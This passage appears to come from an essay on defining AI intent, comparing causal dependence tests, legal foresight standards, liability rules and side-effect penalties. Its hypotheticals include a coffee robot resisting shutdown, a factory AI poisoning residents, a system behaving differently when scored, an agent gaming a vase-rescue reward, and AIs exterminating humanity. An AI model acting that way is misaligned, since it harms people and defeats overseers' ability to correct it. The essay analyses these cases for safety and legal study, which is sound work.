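Everitt and colleagues had already found the same criterion for a related idea, the *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has an incentive to control an event if, under every optimal policy, the agent's expected utility can change when that single event is set to the value it would have had under a different decision. The change carries through to whatever the event affects, and everything else stays as it was.

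Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on, so the system has an incentive to influence the opinions. It might find that a more emotional user is easier to predict, and show posts that stir up strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict. This removes the causal path from the posts through the user's opinions to the reward, so the system gains nothing by changing those opinions.

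The posts may still change the user's opinions. The redesign turns manipulation from a possible means into a possible side effect, and Everitt and colleagues state that their incentive concepts do not cover side effects. In the plant example, the equivalent redesign would make the AI's reward independent of whether the residents manage to close the plant. That would remove the AI's reason to poison them in version (c), but it would not change the AI in version (b).

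Although the two ideas share a criterion, an incentive is a property of the situation, while an intention depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Suppose that the 2 Bob loses from the fire is the value of the garage. If the garage somehow survived and he still collected the money, he would have 10 instead of 8, so there is an instrumental control incentive on what happens to the garage. But he did not light the fire *in order to* lose the garage. If he were going to lose it anyway, not lighting the fire would be worth −2, which is still less than the 8 he gets by lighting it. An AI that mildly disliked killing people but did it for the sake of something else would be in Bob's position. The deaths would lie on a path to its utility, because they would lower it, but the AI would not intend them.

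The dependence test classifies the coffee-fetching robot's avoidance of shutdown as intended. The robot's utility depends only on whether the coffee arrives, and it won't arrive unless the robot stays on. Suppose the coffee is worth 10, someone is about to switch the robot off, and stopping them reduces utility by 1. Resisting is then worth 9, and not resisting is worth 0. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on anyway, not resisting would be worth 10 and the robot would have no reason to resist, so it intends to stay on. If it knocks over a vase on the way to the switch, the breakage is a side effect, because guaranteeing that the vase breaks wouldn't change whether the robot resists.

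Staying on affects the robot's utility only through the coffee, so once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no reason to resist being switched off. Under the refinement about settings, on a day when nobody goes near the switch, the robot does not *intentionally* stay on, because it would have stayed on whatever it did. It may still be following a policy of fighting anyone who tries to switch it off. A long record of peaceful coffee deliveries is therefore weak evidence about whether the robot would allow people to switch it off.

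### What Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner got wrong

The definition adapts an earlier two-stage one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. They first define what it means for an agent to *intend to affect* something. For instance, the agent intends to affect whether the patient lives if some alternative would become at least as good as the chosen action once we fix the patient's fate to what the chosen action would have led to, subject to a similar minimality requirement. They then define the result the agent *intends to bring about* as the best one for the agent of those it thinks its action might lead to.

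The first stage is sound but incomplete, and Ward and colleagues keep its structure. The second stage works for surgery, where survival is the best possible result, but it can give the wrong answer when the best result depends on luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender system whose goal is to keep its user watching. The user watches if the videos are addictive or match the user's taste, but sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which earns the system even more, though the system cannot cause it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the user's watching only in the case where the user is asleep, because that is the best possible result. It does not intend the watching that its addictive videos produce, and the new definition reverses both conclusions.

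The mistake would be serious in the plant example. Suppose the AI in version (c) expects its poison to make the residents ill, but sees a small chance that they will all move away, which would suit it better. If only the best result counts, the AI intends them to leave and does not intend them to fall ill, although it was relying on their illness to keep the plant open. An AI could then escape responsibility for the plan it expected to work just because it saw a small chance of a better result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipate this problem. They remark that when an action's results are uncertain, people speak of what someone "hopes" for, as when a person buys a lottery ticket, and that it may then make sense to count all the reasonably good results instead of only the best.

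Ashton lists seven requirements that a definition of intent for algorithms should meet, and Ward and colleagues say that theirs meets six. For example, an agent can intend an unlikely result or the necessary steps towards a result. They leave out the remaining one, that an agent can *indirectly* intend a side effect, because they want to capture only what the agent was aiming at.

### What the modeller has to decide

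Whoever draws the diagram still has to make two choices, and either can change the answer. One is which alternatives to compare with the agent's choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who can choose between two programmes. The first supports five schools and four clinics, and the second supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, either programme costs 1 to run, and he picks the first, for a total of 8.

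When Daniel's choice is compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics, since doing nothing would be as good only if both were guaranteed. When it is compared with the other programme, he intends only to support the schools. The other programme would be worth 9 if the five schools were guaranteed, but only 5 if the four clinics were. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner see the second result as a problem and suggest comparing his choice with a default such as doing nothing. One could instead say that both results are right, because they answer different questions. Daniel gave money to support the schools and clinics, and he preferred this programme to the other because of the schools. When we ask why an AI poisoned a town, we should likewise say whether we mean why it did so instead of shutting down or why it did so instead of fitting a filter.

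The other choice is which events get their own node, and it brings back the problem of closeness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track that loops back to the main line. The trolley will then hit a man on the side track, and the collision will stop it. If the diagram has one node for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, and the hit alone stops the trolley, the person who diverts it intends the hit but not the death. If the diagram has only a node for the death, that person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the simpler diagram suits someone who cannot imagine the man being hit and surviving, which is close to Harman's reply to Bennett.

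Causal models do not solve the problem of closeness, but they show where the disagreement lies. For the AI that releases a pathogen to stop people interfering, the dispute becomes whether the AI's own model represents death and incapacity separately and, if so, which of them the arrow to "no interference" starts from. This is a question about the AI rather than about the word "intend", though it will probably be hard to answer for a real system.

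*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) discusses a similar difficulty in formal logics where an agent who intends one thing automatically intends everything it entails, and calls this "the problem of side-effects". Duff's first proposal about beheading and death would have the same consequence if applied to everything an agent intends. In a causal influence model, an agent does not automatically intend the consequences of what it intends, because an event counts as intended only if it belongs to a minimal set.

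Minimality can, however, exclude an outcome that the agent wanted. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student values good grades and the job they will get her at 10 each, and studying at -1. She would stop studying if the grades were guaranteed, because they would also get her the job, but a guaranteed job would not be enough, because she would still want the grades. The definition then implies that she intends to get the grades but not the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the right answer by adding a node for her sense of accomplishment, which separates the grades as a means from the satisfaction she takes in them. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their model of an AI that valued power both for its own sake and as a way to increase output would need a similar extra node.

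### Rival definitions since 2024

No definition of intention is generally accepted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls formally defining intention an open problem and proposes a graded measure, an "intention quotient". An agent is committed to a goal if its quotient for that goal stays high until it believes that it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. This resembles Bratman's idea that intentions resist reconsideration. The inequality does not capture this resistance because it concerns the reasons for a single choice of policy.

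*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' test but applies it to the design of an algorithm. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This may be a sensible way to judge developers, but it is a poor way to judge a misaligned system. The people who built the factory's AI wanted output, and the poisoning in version (c) was not part of their reasons.

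Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, go further and object to including the agent in the diagram at all. Once a model has nodes for decisions and utilities, they argue, the agent becomes one more mechanism, and the model no longer separates what the system does by itself from what happens when somebody acts on it. They also object that such models create loops by linking the effects of an action back to the action. This objection does not seem to apply to Ward and colleagues, whose diagrams exclude loops by definition.

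Compagno and Zennaro instead use two copies of the same causal diagram, with the same random factors. One copy represents what would have happened without the agent, and the other what happens when the agent acts. The agent's action in the second copy depends on some event in the first. For example, people turn on the heater because the room would otherwise be cold. They call such an action an *intentional intervention*, and the event it depends on is the agent's goal.

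They apply this to smoking, which causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. Someone who smokes only for pleasure would stop if smoking no longer gave pleasure, but not if it no longer left tar. The tar plays the same part as Alice's car. An observer can find the goal by intervening on the action's effects and seeing which one changes the agent's behaviour. Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that testing every combination of effects does not scale to large systems.

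Their method can also reveal that an agent is present. In a causal diagram of a room, the weather and the heater might both affect the temperature but not each other. If the data show that the heater comes on whenever the weather is bad, then either the diagram is wrong or an agent is watching the temperature and adjusting the heater. An investigator who doesn't yet know whether an AI has been interfering with a system could use such a clue. Ward and colleagues' definition, which starts from a known agent, doesn't provide one. So far Compagno and Zennaro have demonstrated the idea only on small simulated examples.

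They do not assume that the agent is rational or that anyone can write down its utility function, which is an advantage when the agent is a trained system. But they do assume that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system it acts on, and their definition covers only one action with one goal. The assumption about knowledge excludes the nervous nephew and the AI in version (a). They suggest that handling more complicated cases would require representing what the agent believes, and they cite Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025) for work on this. For an AI with several goals and some false beliefs, Ward and colleagues' definition fits better in principle, if somebody can find out what the AI believes and wants.

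## The view that foreseen harm counts as intended

The foresight test requires knowing only what an agent expected, whereas the dependence test requires finding out what it wanted. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick proposed that for exact moral or legal discussion we should count as intended every consequence that the agent foresaw as certain or probable. He argued that people can't escape responsibility for a foreseen bad result by pleading that they didn't desire it, either for its own sake or as a means, because they chose it along with what they wanted. In version (b) of the plant example, the AI chose more output with illness over less output without it.

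Sidgwick keeps the distinction between (b) and (c) but expresses it with the word "motive", which he uses for the consequences an agent desires, or for the desire itself. A man who lies in court to save his father has a good motive but a wrong intention. In these terms, the AIs in (b) and (c) both intend the illness but have different motives.

Sidgwick also discussed a case from Bentham in which a man prosecutes someone he believes to be guilty, but does it out of malice. The man can resist any temptation he may feel to take unfair advantage or add needless insults. But when duty and malice would both lead him to exactly the same act, Sidgwick thought, he cannot choose which one he acts from. So an observer can learn about his motive only from details on which duty and malice would differ. Bennett looked for the difference between his bombers in the same kind of detail.

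Another advantage of the foresight test is that it largely avoids the problem of closeness. We don't have to decide whether Terror Bomber needed the civilians dead or only apparently dead, because he knew they would die. An agent that plans in very fine detail can't excuse itself by describing its aims so narrowly that they include no harm.

The test also covers what may be the most common kind of harm. Hal Ashton argues in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that, unless an algorithm actively aims at crime, it is more likely to do criminal harm as a side effect, because it single-mindedly pursues one outcome and lacks common sense. If he is right, a test that covers only deliberate harm will miss most of the harm algorithms do.

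### From purpose down to negligence

Criminal law already grades harm partly by knowledge. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for American states, has four mental states. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that they run from most to least culpable, and that the drafters wanted legislatures to use them instead of vague words like "maliciously" and "wickedly". Pennsylvania, for example, did so in its General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, although that statute calls the most culpable mental state "intentionally" instead of "purposely".

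| Mental state | What it takes | In the plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent's conscious object is to cause the result. | Version (c): the AI poisons the residents to keep the plant open. |
| Knowledge | The agent is aware that the result is practically certain. | Version (b), if the AI is practically sure that the waste will make people ill. |
| Recklessness | The agent consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. | Version (b), if the AI thinks only that there is a fair chance of illness. |
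| Negligence | The agent is unaware of a risk that it should have noticed. | Version (a), if a competent manager would have checked where the waste goes. |

Strict liability is the level below negligence, and it requires only that harm occurred. Version (a) falls under strict liability if nobody could have known that the waste reached the town.

The mental states apply to particular results, not to the agent as a whole. In (c), the AI makes the residents ill purposely. If it needed them only to be ill but was sure that some would die, it killed those people knowingly. Whether such deaths are strictly a means has long been argued, but the answer determines only whether the AI caused them purposely or knowingly, and in England knowledge can be enough for murder. The law counts means as fully intended. In 1960 an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption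 had still intended to corrupt a public official.

Purpose and knowledge depend on what the agent believed, while negligence depends only on an outside standard. Recklessness depends on both, because the agent must be aware of the risk and an outside standard determines whether the risk was unjustifiable. A 1961 ruling in England applied an outside standard to murder, so that a person was taken to intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of his act. English law later abandoned this position because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

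Today an English jury may infer an intention to kill from foresight only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated this. When both conditions are met, the wording of the rule allows the jury to infer intention but does not require it. Sidgwick went further and equated foreseeing a result with intending it, even when the result was only probable.

An agent might stay ignorant on purpose. Courts have sometimes treated this *wilful blindness* as equivalent to knowledge, and American agencies have used the idea against company officers who delegated environmental matters to avoid blame. If the AI in version (a) had switched off the sensor in the river because it didn't want to know, a court that took this view would treat it like the AI in (b).

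### The bomb on the plane

In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton tests two mathematical accounts of intention on an example from the Law Commission, the body that proposes legal reforms in England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He knows that everyone on board will die, but says he didn't want them to.

Ashton gives the insurance payout a value of 100 to the owner. The deaths have some negative value, say −50. If the owner leaves the bomb at home, he goes shopping instead, which is worth 1. In the first version of the example, the explosion, the payout and the passengers' deaths are all certain if he plants the bomb. Bombing the plane is then worth 50 to him, more than shopping, so he does it.

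One of the accounts is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still has a reason to act:

- If the payout were guaranteed without a bomb, shopping would be worth 101, so he would go shopping. He intends the payout.
- If the explosion were guaranteed, it would bring both the payout and the deaths, and shopping would be worth 51. That still beats 50, so he intends the explosion, as a means.
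- If only the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth −49 and he would still plant the bomb. He doesn't intend the deaths.

Once the deaths are guaranteed, they count equally against both options, so how much he minds them makes no difference if he is still willing to go ahead.

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2015) gives the other account. It takes the best outcome the agent foresees, rules out one event in it at a time, and checks whether the agent's best choice changes. If the insurer couldn't pay, or the plane couldn't explode, the owner would go shopping. If the passengers couldn't die, he would still plant the bomb. Although one account supposes that the deaths would happen whatever he did and the other that they couldn't happen, both imply that he intended the explosion and the payout but not the deaths.

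This is the dependence test working as designed, and it agrees with what the owner says about himself. Ashton doesn't think a court should accept that as a defence, so he adds a definition of *oblique intent*. If an agent intends some result, it also obliquely intends a separate side effect when either of these probabilities, as the agent estimates them, is above a threshold C:

> P(side effect, given the action) > C
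>
> P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > C

C can be any number between 0 and 1, but it should be close to 1 to match the legal idea of practical certainty. With a reliable bomb, both probabilities are 1, so the owner obliquely intends the deaths.

The two come apart if the bomb is unreliable. Suppose it has a 1.5% chance of exploding. The chance that planting it kills anyone is then only 1.5%, far below any sensible threshold. But if the owner gets what he wants, the plane has exploded and everyone on it is dead, so the second probability is still 1. Without this second condition, a poor chance of success would give him an excuse that the law denies to people who aim at a death. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill if he hits. (On the *Model Penal Code*'s wording, which asks whether the *conduct* is practically certain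 to cause the result, the owner of the unreliable bomb would seem to be only reckless. Ashton takes his second condition from the Law Commission.)

The same thing could happen at the plant. Suppose the AI tries a new process that it thinks has a one in five chance of working. If the process works, output will triple and the waste will certainly poison the river, but if it fails, there will be no waste. The AI thinks illness is only 20% likely, but it knows that it can't succeed without making people ill.

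The definition uses the agent's own estimates, so an owner who unknowingly bought a fake bomb from the police still obliquely intends the deaths. It also excludes outcomes opposite to the agent's aim, such as the death of a patient a surgeon is trying to save. On one reading, the surgeon does obliquely intend the wound, and Ashton accepts that a separate doctrine, such as necessity or double effect, has to excuse the surgeon.

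Ashton points out that oblique intent has a practical advantage over the two accounts he started with. Both of those require knowing the agent's utility function, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's also requires its values for situations that make no sense, such as a payout for a plane that never exploded. Oblique intent requires knowing only what the agent forecast and, for the first condition, that it was aiming at something else.

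### Foreseeing too much and too little

Distinguishing knowing from not knowing is useful because it separates (a) from (b), which the dependence test can't do. In (a), telling the AI about the town might be enough to stop the poisoning, while in (b) it would change nothing.

The definition is a problem for agents that foresee a great deal, because a system able to foresee nearly everything would intend nearly everything. Even in the plane example, Ashton finds that the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which he calls slightly strange. An AI running a national vaccination programme might expect to save ten thousand lives and be practically certain that a few people will die from reactions to the vaccine. On the definition, it obliquely intends those deaths. If it cancelled the programme, it would be just as certain that thousands would die of the disease, so unless we treat inaction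 differently, it "intends" deaths whichever option it chooses.

Scale has a similar effect even when each predicted risk is small because, as Ashton observes, automation can repeat a tiny risk until harm becomes likely. Suppose each day of production carries a one in a thousand chance of a leak that poisons someone. The AI is never close to sure that a given day's production will cause harm, but the chance of at least one such leak over ten years is about 97%. Whether the AI "knows" that it will poison someone depends on whether we take its action to be one day's production or the decision to run the plant for ten years.

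Sidgwick could reply that if an agent is responsible for everything it foresees, we should then ask whether the harm was justified, and in the vaccination programme it obviously was. I think that's a good reply if the question is about blame. But it doesn't help someone who wants the word "intended" to pick out the dangerous systems, because the word would apply to both the vaccination AI and the AI in version (c).

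The foresight test has the opposite problem with systems that foresee very little. *Model-free* reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that have tended to earn reward, without explicitly predicting what each action will lead to. Such systems have beaten the best human players at several games. If one of them ran the factory and poisoned the town, there might be no forecast to find. Ashton suggests that an algorithm could also conceivably keep its forecasts wrong to avoid intending crimes. The foresight test treats both systems more leniently than one that models the river accurately, although only the accurate system could choose to spare the town.

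The law can deal with culpable ignorance among people by asking what a reasonable person would have realised. Jurors are good at this because they share common sense with the accused. They don't share it with an algorithm, and two algorithms may not share a common sense with each other. Ashton discusses a proposal to use the current state of the art as the benchmark, which would require experts to explain to the court what such an algorithm ought to know.

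### What it takes for an AI to know something

A judge in an English murder trial told the jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. Ashton thinks intent is easier to establish in algorithms, because investigators can look inside them. This is plausible for a program that records a probability for each outcome. It is less clear what to look for in a language model, which has no labelled list of its beliefs.

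Suppose that such a model runs the plant in version (a), and that investigators find the following:

- Its written reasoning never mentions the town.
- A *probe*, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, can predict from that activity that the river is contaminated.
- Its files include a map showing that the river supplies the town, but there is no sign that it ever opened the map.

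Whether the model knew depends on what counts as knowledge. Its stated reasoning showed no knowledge of the harm, but its internal representations included at least the fact that the river was contaminated. It could also have used all the relevant information, though a court would probably call failing to do so negligence rather than knowledge.

Shah and colleagues choose a broad version of the middle option. They count harm as knowing if it happens for an *intrinsic reason*, meaning a factor that the AI could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. The factor counts if a probe could find it, even if the model can't put it into words. By contrast, if an AI jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, they count the harm as a mistake, because it happens due to a fact outside the system.

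This is a sensible way to sort failures by where engineers should look for the fault, but it isn't quite what the law means by knowledge. One of their examples is a system that marks down loan applicants from a minority group. Some part of the model responds to the applicant's group, so the reason for the harm is inside the model, but the model need not have predicted that anyone would suffer. Conversely, a probe that detects contamination at the factory shows that the information is present in the AI, but not that it influenced what the AI did with the waste.

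Another approach is to judge foresight from a system's behaviour, without examining its internals. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 for each of purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averaging the five scores. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the test and that a system might behave differently when it is being scored.

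The average does not separate purpose from foresight, which is the distinction that matters here. A system that scores 4 for purpose and 0 for foresight gets the same average as one with those scores reversed, if the other three scores match. The scores also describe a system's general abilities, so a system with a high foresight score may still have failed to foresee a particular harm.

Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that developers could limit a system's foresight by restricting how far ahead it plans. That might well make it less able to scheme. But it could also turn the AI in version (b) into the one in version (a), and the residents would still be poisoned.

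### Risky agents without intentions

One might instead stop asking what the AI knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that present-day AI programs don't have intentions the way people do, and that a law that requires intentions may leave no one liable. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an AI traditionally can't be guilty of a crime because it lacks legal personhood, intent, capacity or knowledge, and when the AI itself is the mastermind, there may be no responsible human either.

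Ayres and Balkin propose that courts should presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions when a legal rule requires intention. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a person, they think courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI took reasonable care. If a human doing the same job would be held to a stricter standard than reasonable care, as someone managing a client's money is, that standard should apply to the AI's work too. They argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

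The presumption resembles the objective standard that English law adopted for murder in 1961 and later abandoned. Ayres and Balkin respond to people alarmed by this that the best reasons for examining a defendant's state of mind concern human liberty. American courts, for example, require proof that someone who made an online threat understood that he was frightening people, partly because a looser rule would deter others from speaking freely. A program has no such freedom to lose, and because the people behind it pay, it isn't imprisoned for an honest mistake.

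They apply the idea to a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the model lied, and that it should be compared to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. The question is then whether the company tested the model and fitted reasonable filters.

In the factory case, this is a big improvement on arguing about probes. The company should have found out where its waste went, and it would be liable in all three versions if a reasonable company would have prevented the poisoning. The residents wouldn't have to prove anything about the AI's state of mind, and the company would have a reason to fit the filter before anyone fell ill.

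Other legal scholars want to keep some notion of AI intention. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. They don't think this requires making AI systems legal persons. *Operational Agency* (2026) infers a mental state from the goal a system pursues. A goal such as maximising engagement whatever the consequences, which foreseeably leads to harmful content, may point to recklessness or negligence rather than specific intent. A goal of maximising output whatever the consequences would presumably be treated the same way, though Ashton would say that the AI in (b) obliquely intended the illness if it was nearly certain.

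Ayres and Balkin can ignore this disagreement because they are assigning costs, not explaining behaviour. The American tort rule they cite treats someone who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain "as if he had in fact desired to produce the result". That assumption is harmless in a judgment about damages but would be misleading in a forecast, because only an AI that really desired the illness would try to get round a filter that didn't hinder its other goals.

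The difference still has some bearing in court, because what counts as reasonable care depends on what the system is likely to do. A filter and an occasional inspection might be enough for the AI in version (b), but a company that fitted a filter and gave the AI in (c) control of the valves would have been careless. The company could find that out beforehand only by learning something about why its AI acts as it does.

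## The view that indifference explains the harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. He is responding to people who doubt that an AI would kill anyone because they can't see why a machine would hate people, which is a common objection. In his best-known sentence, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

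The sentence comes from a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He had already distinguished "uncaring" AI from "hostile" AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In a later exchange, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduces, he added that for an AI that wants only paperclips, leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the paperclips it could have made out of you.

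Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, the chapter explains what motive an AI would have for wiping people out and why it wouldn't just leave them alone in such a big universe. Soares summarized the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

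The claim is strong because it assumes little about the AI's goal, only that the goal leaves people out. Engineers have noticed the same thing on a smaller scale. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, quote an earlier warning by Amodei and colleagues that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the rest. An agent pursuing it might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

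Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, uses horses to illustrate harm from indifference. Their numbers fell dramatically once people had cars, though nobody had anything against them. The remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them.

### Three things "indifferent" can mean

When an AI knowingly lets people die for a small gain, it is natural to call it indifferent, but the word could describe any of these conditions:

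- **No weight.** The deaths count for nothing in the AI's goal. Only this is indifference in the strict sense.
- **Outbid weight.** The AI would rather people lived, but it wants something else more.
- **Unused weight.** The AI puts a high value on people's lives, but the value doesn't reach the decision. Perhaps it never asked where the waste goes, or it handed the production schedule to a routine that looks only at output.

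The right fix depends on how much the AI cares about human lives. If it cares but didn't take the deaths into account, telling it about them may be enough. If it cares, but less than it cares about its goal, making the safe option less of a setback to that goal fixes the problem. If it doesn't care at all, neither change helps unless the safe option becomes better for its goal than the lethal one.

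Suppose the AI in the plant example has a fast plan that yields 100 and kills people in the town, and a clean plan that yields 99.9 and kills nobody. Let *w* be the value it places on avoiding the deaths, in the same units. The fast plan is worth 100 − *w* to it, so it chooses the clean plan only if *w* is more than 0.1.

If it chooses the fast plan, we learn that *w* is at most 0.1 (assuming it took the deaths into account). We don't learn that *w* is zero. To find that out we have to change the price:

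| Value of avoiding the deaths | Clean plan yields 40 | Yields 99.9 | Yields 99.99 | Yields 100.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (cares a good deal) | fast | clean | clean | clean |
| 0.05 (cares a little) | fast | fast | clean | clean |
| 0 (indifferent) | fast | fast | fast | clean |
| −5 (wants the deaths) | fast | fast | fast | fast |

So even an AI that cares a good deal will kill if the clean plan is bad enough, and killing for a tiny gain is much stronger evidence of indifference than killing for a large one. The last column shows the difference between indifference and malice. An indifferent AI takes the clean plan whenever it yields even slightly more than the lethal one, while the malicious AI takes it only if it yields more than 105.

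The AI also needs a higher weight to choose the clean plan when the deaths are uncertain. If the fast plan has only a one in a hundred chance of killing the residents, the AI chooses the clean plan only if *w* is more than 10. An AI with a weight of 5 will still choose the fast plan, even though its weight is fifty times what would be needed if the deaths were certain.

Soares and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree in the comments under Soares's post, in large part about whether the weight would be zero or merely small. Christiano argues that sparing humanity would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a tiny preference, for people or against them, would decide the matter. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about *something*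 like people, but he suspects that it would then build an improved facsimile of them. In the table's terms, that AI would put a positive weight on something other than people themselves.

### An indifferent AI can still need the harm

Indifference is a poor test for sought harm because an agent can be indifferent to an outcome and still use it as a means. The AI in version (c) of the plant example gives the residents' health no weight, yet its plan works only if they fall ill. If poisoning them yields 100 and leaving them alone yields 20, *w* would have to exceed 80 to stop it. The AI in version (b) would behave the same way if the only available filter cut output by four fifths. The value of *w* needed to stop the AI shows how much it gains from the harmful plan, but not whether that gain comes from the harm.

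Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes Yudkowsky telling the podcast *Hard Fork* that something very powerful and indifferent to you "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect". The dependence test is meant to tell these two cases apart.

Soares's post is about an AI that is "truly indifferent" to people, and it gives several reasons why such an AI would kill them:

- The AI could burn living things for energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.
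- The AI could enclose the sun or take it apart, and the Earth would freeze.
- People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them is easier than watching them forever.

The freezing is a side effect, because the AI's goals would be served just as well if people had another source of heat. Killing possible builders of a rival and burning people for fuel are both means. In Quinn's terms, the first is eliminative and the second opportunistic. (One could reply that an AI burning people for fuel needs only their bodies and not their deaths, which is the problem of closeness again.) So the famous sentence about atoms describes harm as a means, or something very near it, although Soares calls the deaths a side effect in his summary of the book.

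These reasons would also lead an AI to act differently if everyone moved to a well-heated colony around another star. An AI that wanted only the sun would let them go. One that wanted their bodies for fuel would follow only if the fuel were worth the trip, which seems unlikely. One that feared a rival would have as much reason to pursue them as before, perhaps more, because they would be harder to watch.

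A single scenario can include both incidental and deliberate harm. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an economy that robots run mostly for one another. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. Some of them protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman classify the story as unintentional because nobody in it has the goal of killing humanity. That's fair for the people who starve, but the machines kill the protesters on purpose, even though the same lack of concern lies behind both.

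Indifference rules out malice as the explanation for the harm, but little else. This is still useful to anyone who felt safe because machines don't hate.

### What indifference predicts about the price

One can reply that knowing the AI is indifferent still helps us judge how much it would take to avert the harm. In the example with plans worth 100 and 99.9, adding slightly more than 0.1 to the value of the clean plan would make an indifferent AI choose it and so save the town. If the AI valued the deaths at 5, we would have to add more than 5.1.

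The reply is right, but it sets only an upper limit on how much the AI would have to give up to avoid the harm. The limit is low when the harm is incidental and a harmless alternative is nearly as good. In version (c), the limit is 80.

An AI that cares a little about people also has a reason to put a little effort into finding a less harmful plan. An indifferent AI has no such reason, and it would have no preference between the two plans if they served its goals equally well. Even if a plan would avoid the harm with little loss to the AI's goals, nobody may use it, especially if the people who would have suggested it no longer have any influence.

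Paying an indifferent AI not to pollute a river also has a drawback. The pollution was a side effect, but once the AI learns that people will pay to prevent it, the AI has a reason to threaten rivers it would otherwise have left alone.

### Charging the AI for side effects

If the AI gives the harm no weight, designers can try to add one. It is hopeless to list everything that an AI should leave intact, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on disruption. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the reward at every step:

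> reward for the task − β × (deviation from a baseline)

The baseline is the state the world would otherwise be in, for example if the agent had done nothing, and β sets how heavily deviations from it count. The measure of deviation, *relative reachability*, is based on how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline. It averages these losses and ignores any gains. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, so it incurs a large penalty.

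*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. For each goal, it compares how well the agent could do after the proposed action with how well it could do after doing nothing, and adds up the differences. The goals don't have to be sensible. In small grid worlds, the method avoided side effects with randomly generated goals, and in one set of tests five were enough.

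These penalties don't depend on the agent's motive. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent that walks around a vase but still breaks eggs to make an omelette, and they get it by balancing reward against penalty, so the agent avoids harm only when the penalty outweighs the reward gained. Suppose that breaking either the vase or the eggs carries a penalty of 5. Walking through the vase gains the agent only 1 in reward, so it goes around. The omelette brings a reward of 50, so the agent breaks the eggs. But if the vase blocked the only route to a reward of 50, the agent would break that too, and the breakage would still be a side effect.

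A badly chosen baseline can even turn a side effect into a means. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. Some versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, if an AI with this baseline saved residents' lives by cleaning up a river, it would have a reason to kill them afterward. Krakovna and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each action with skipping only that action, and by following both branches forward to catch delayed effects.

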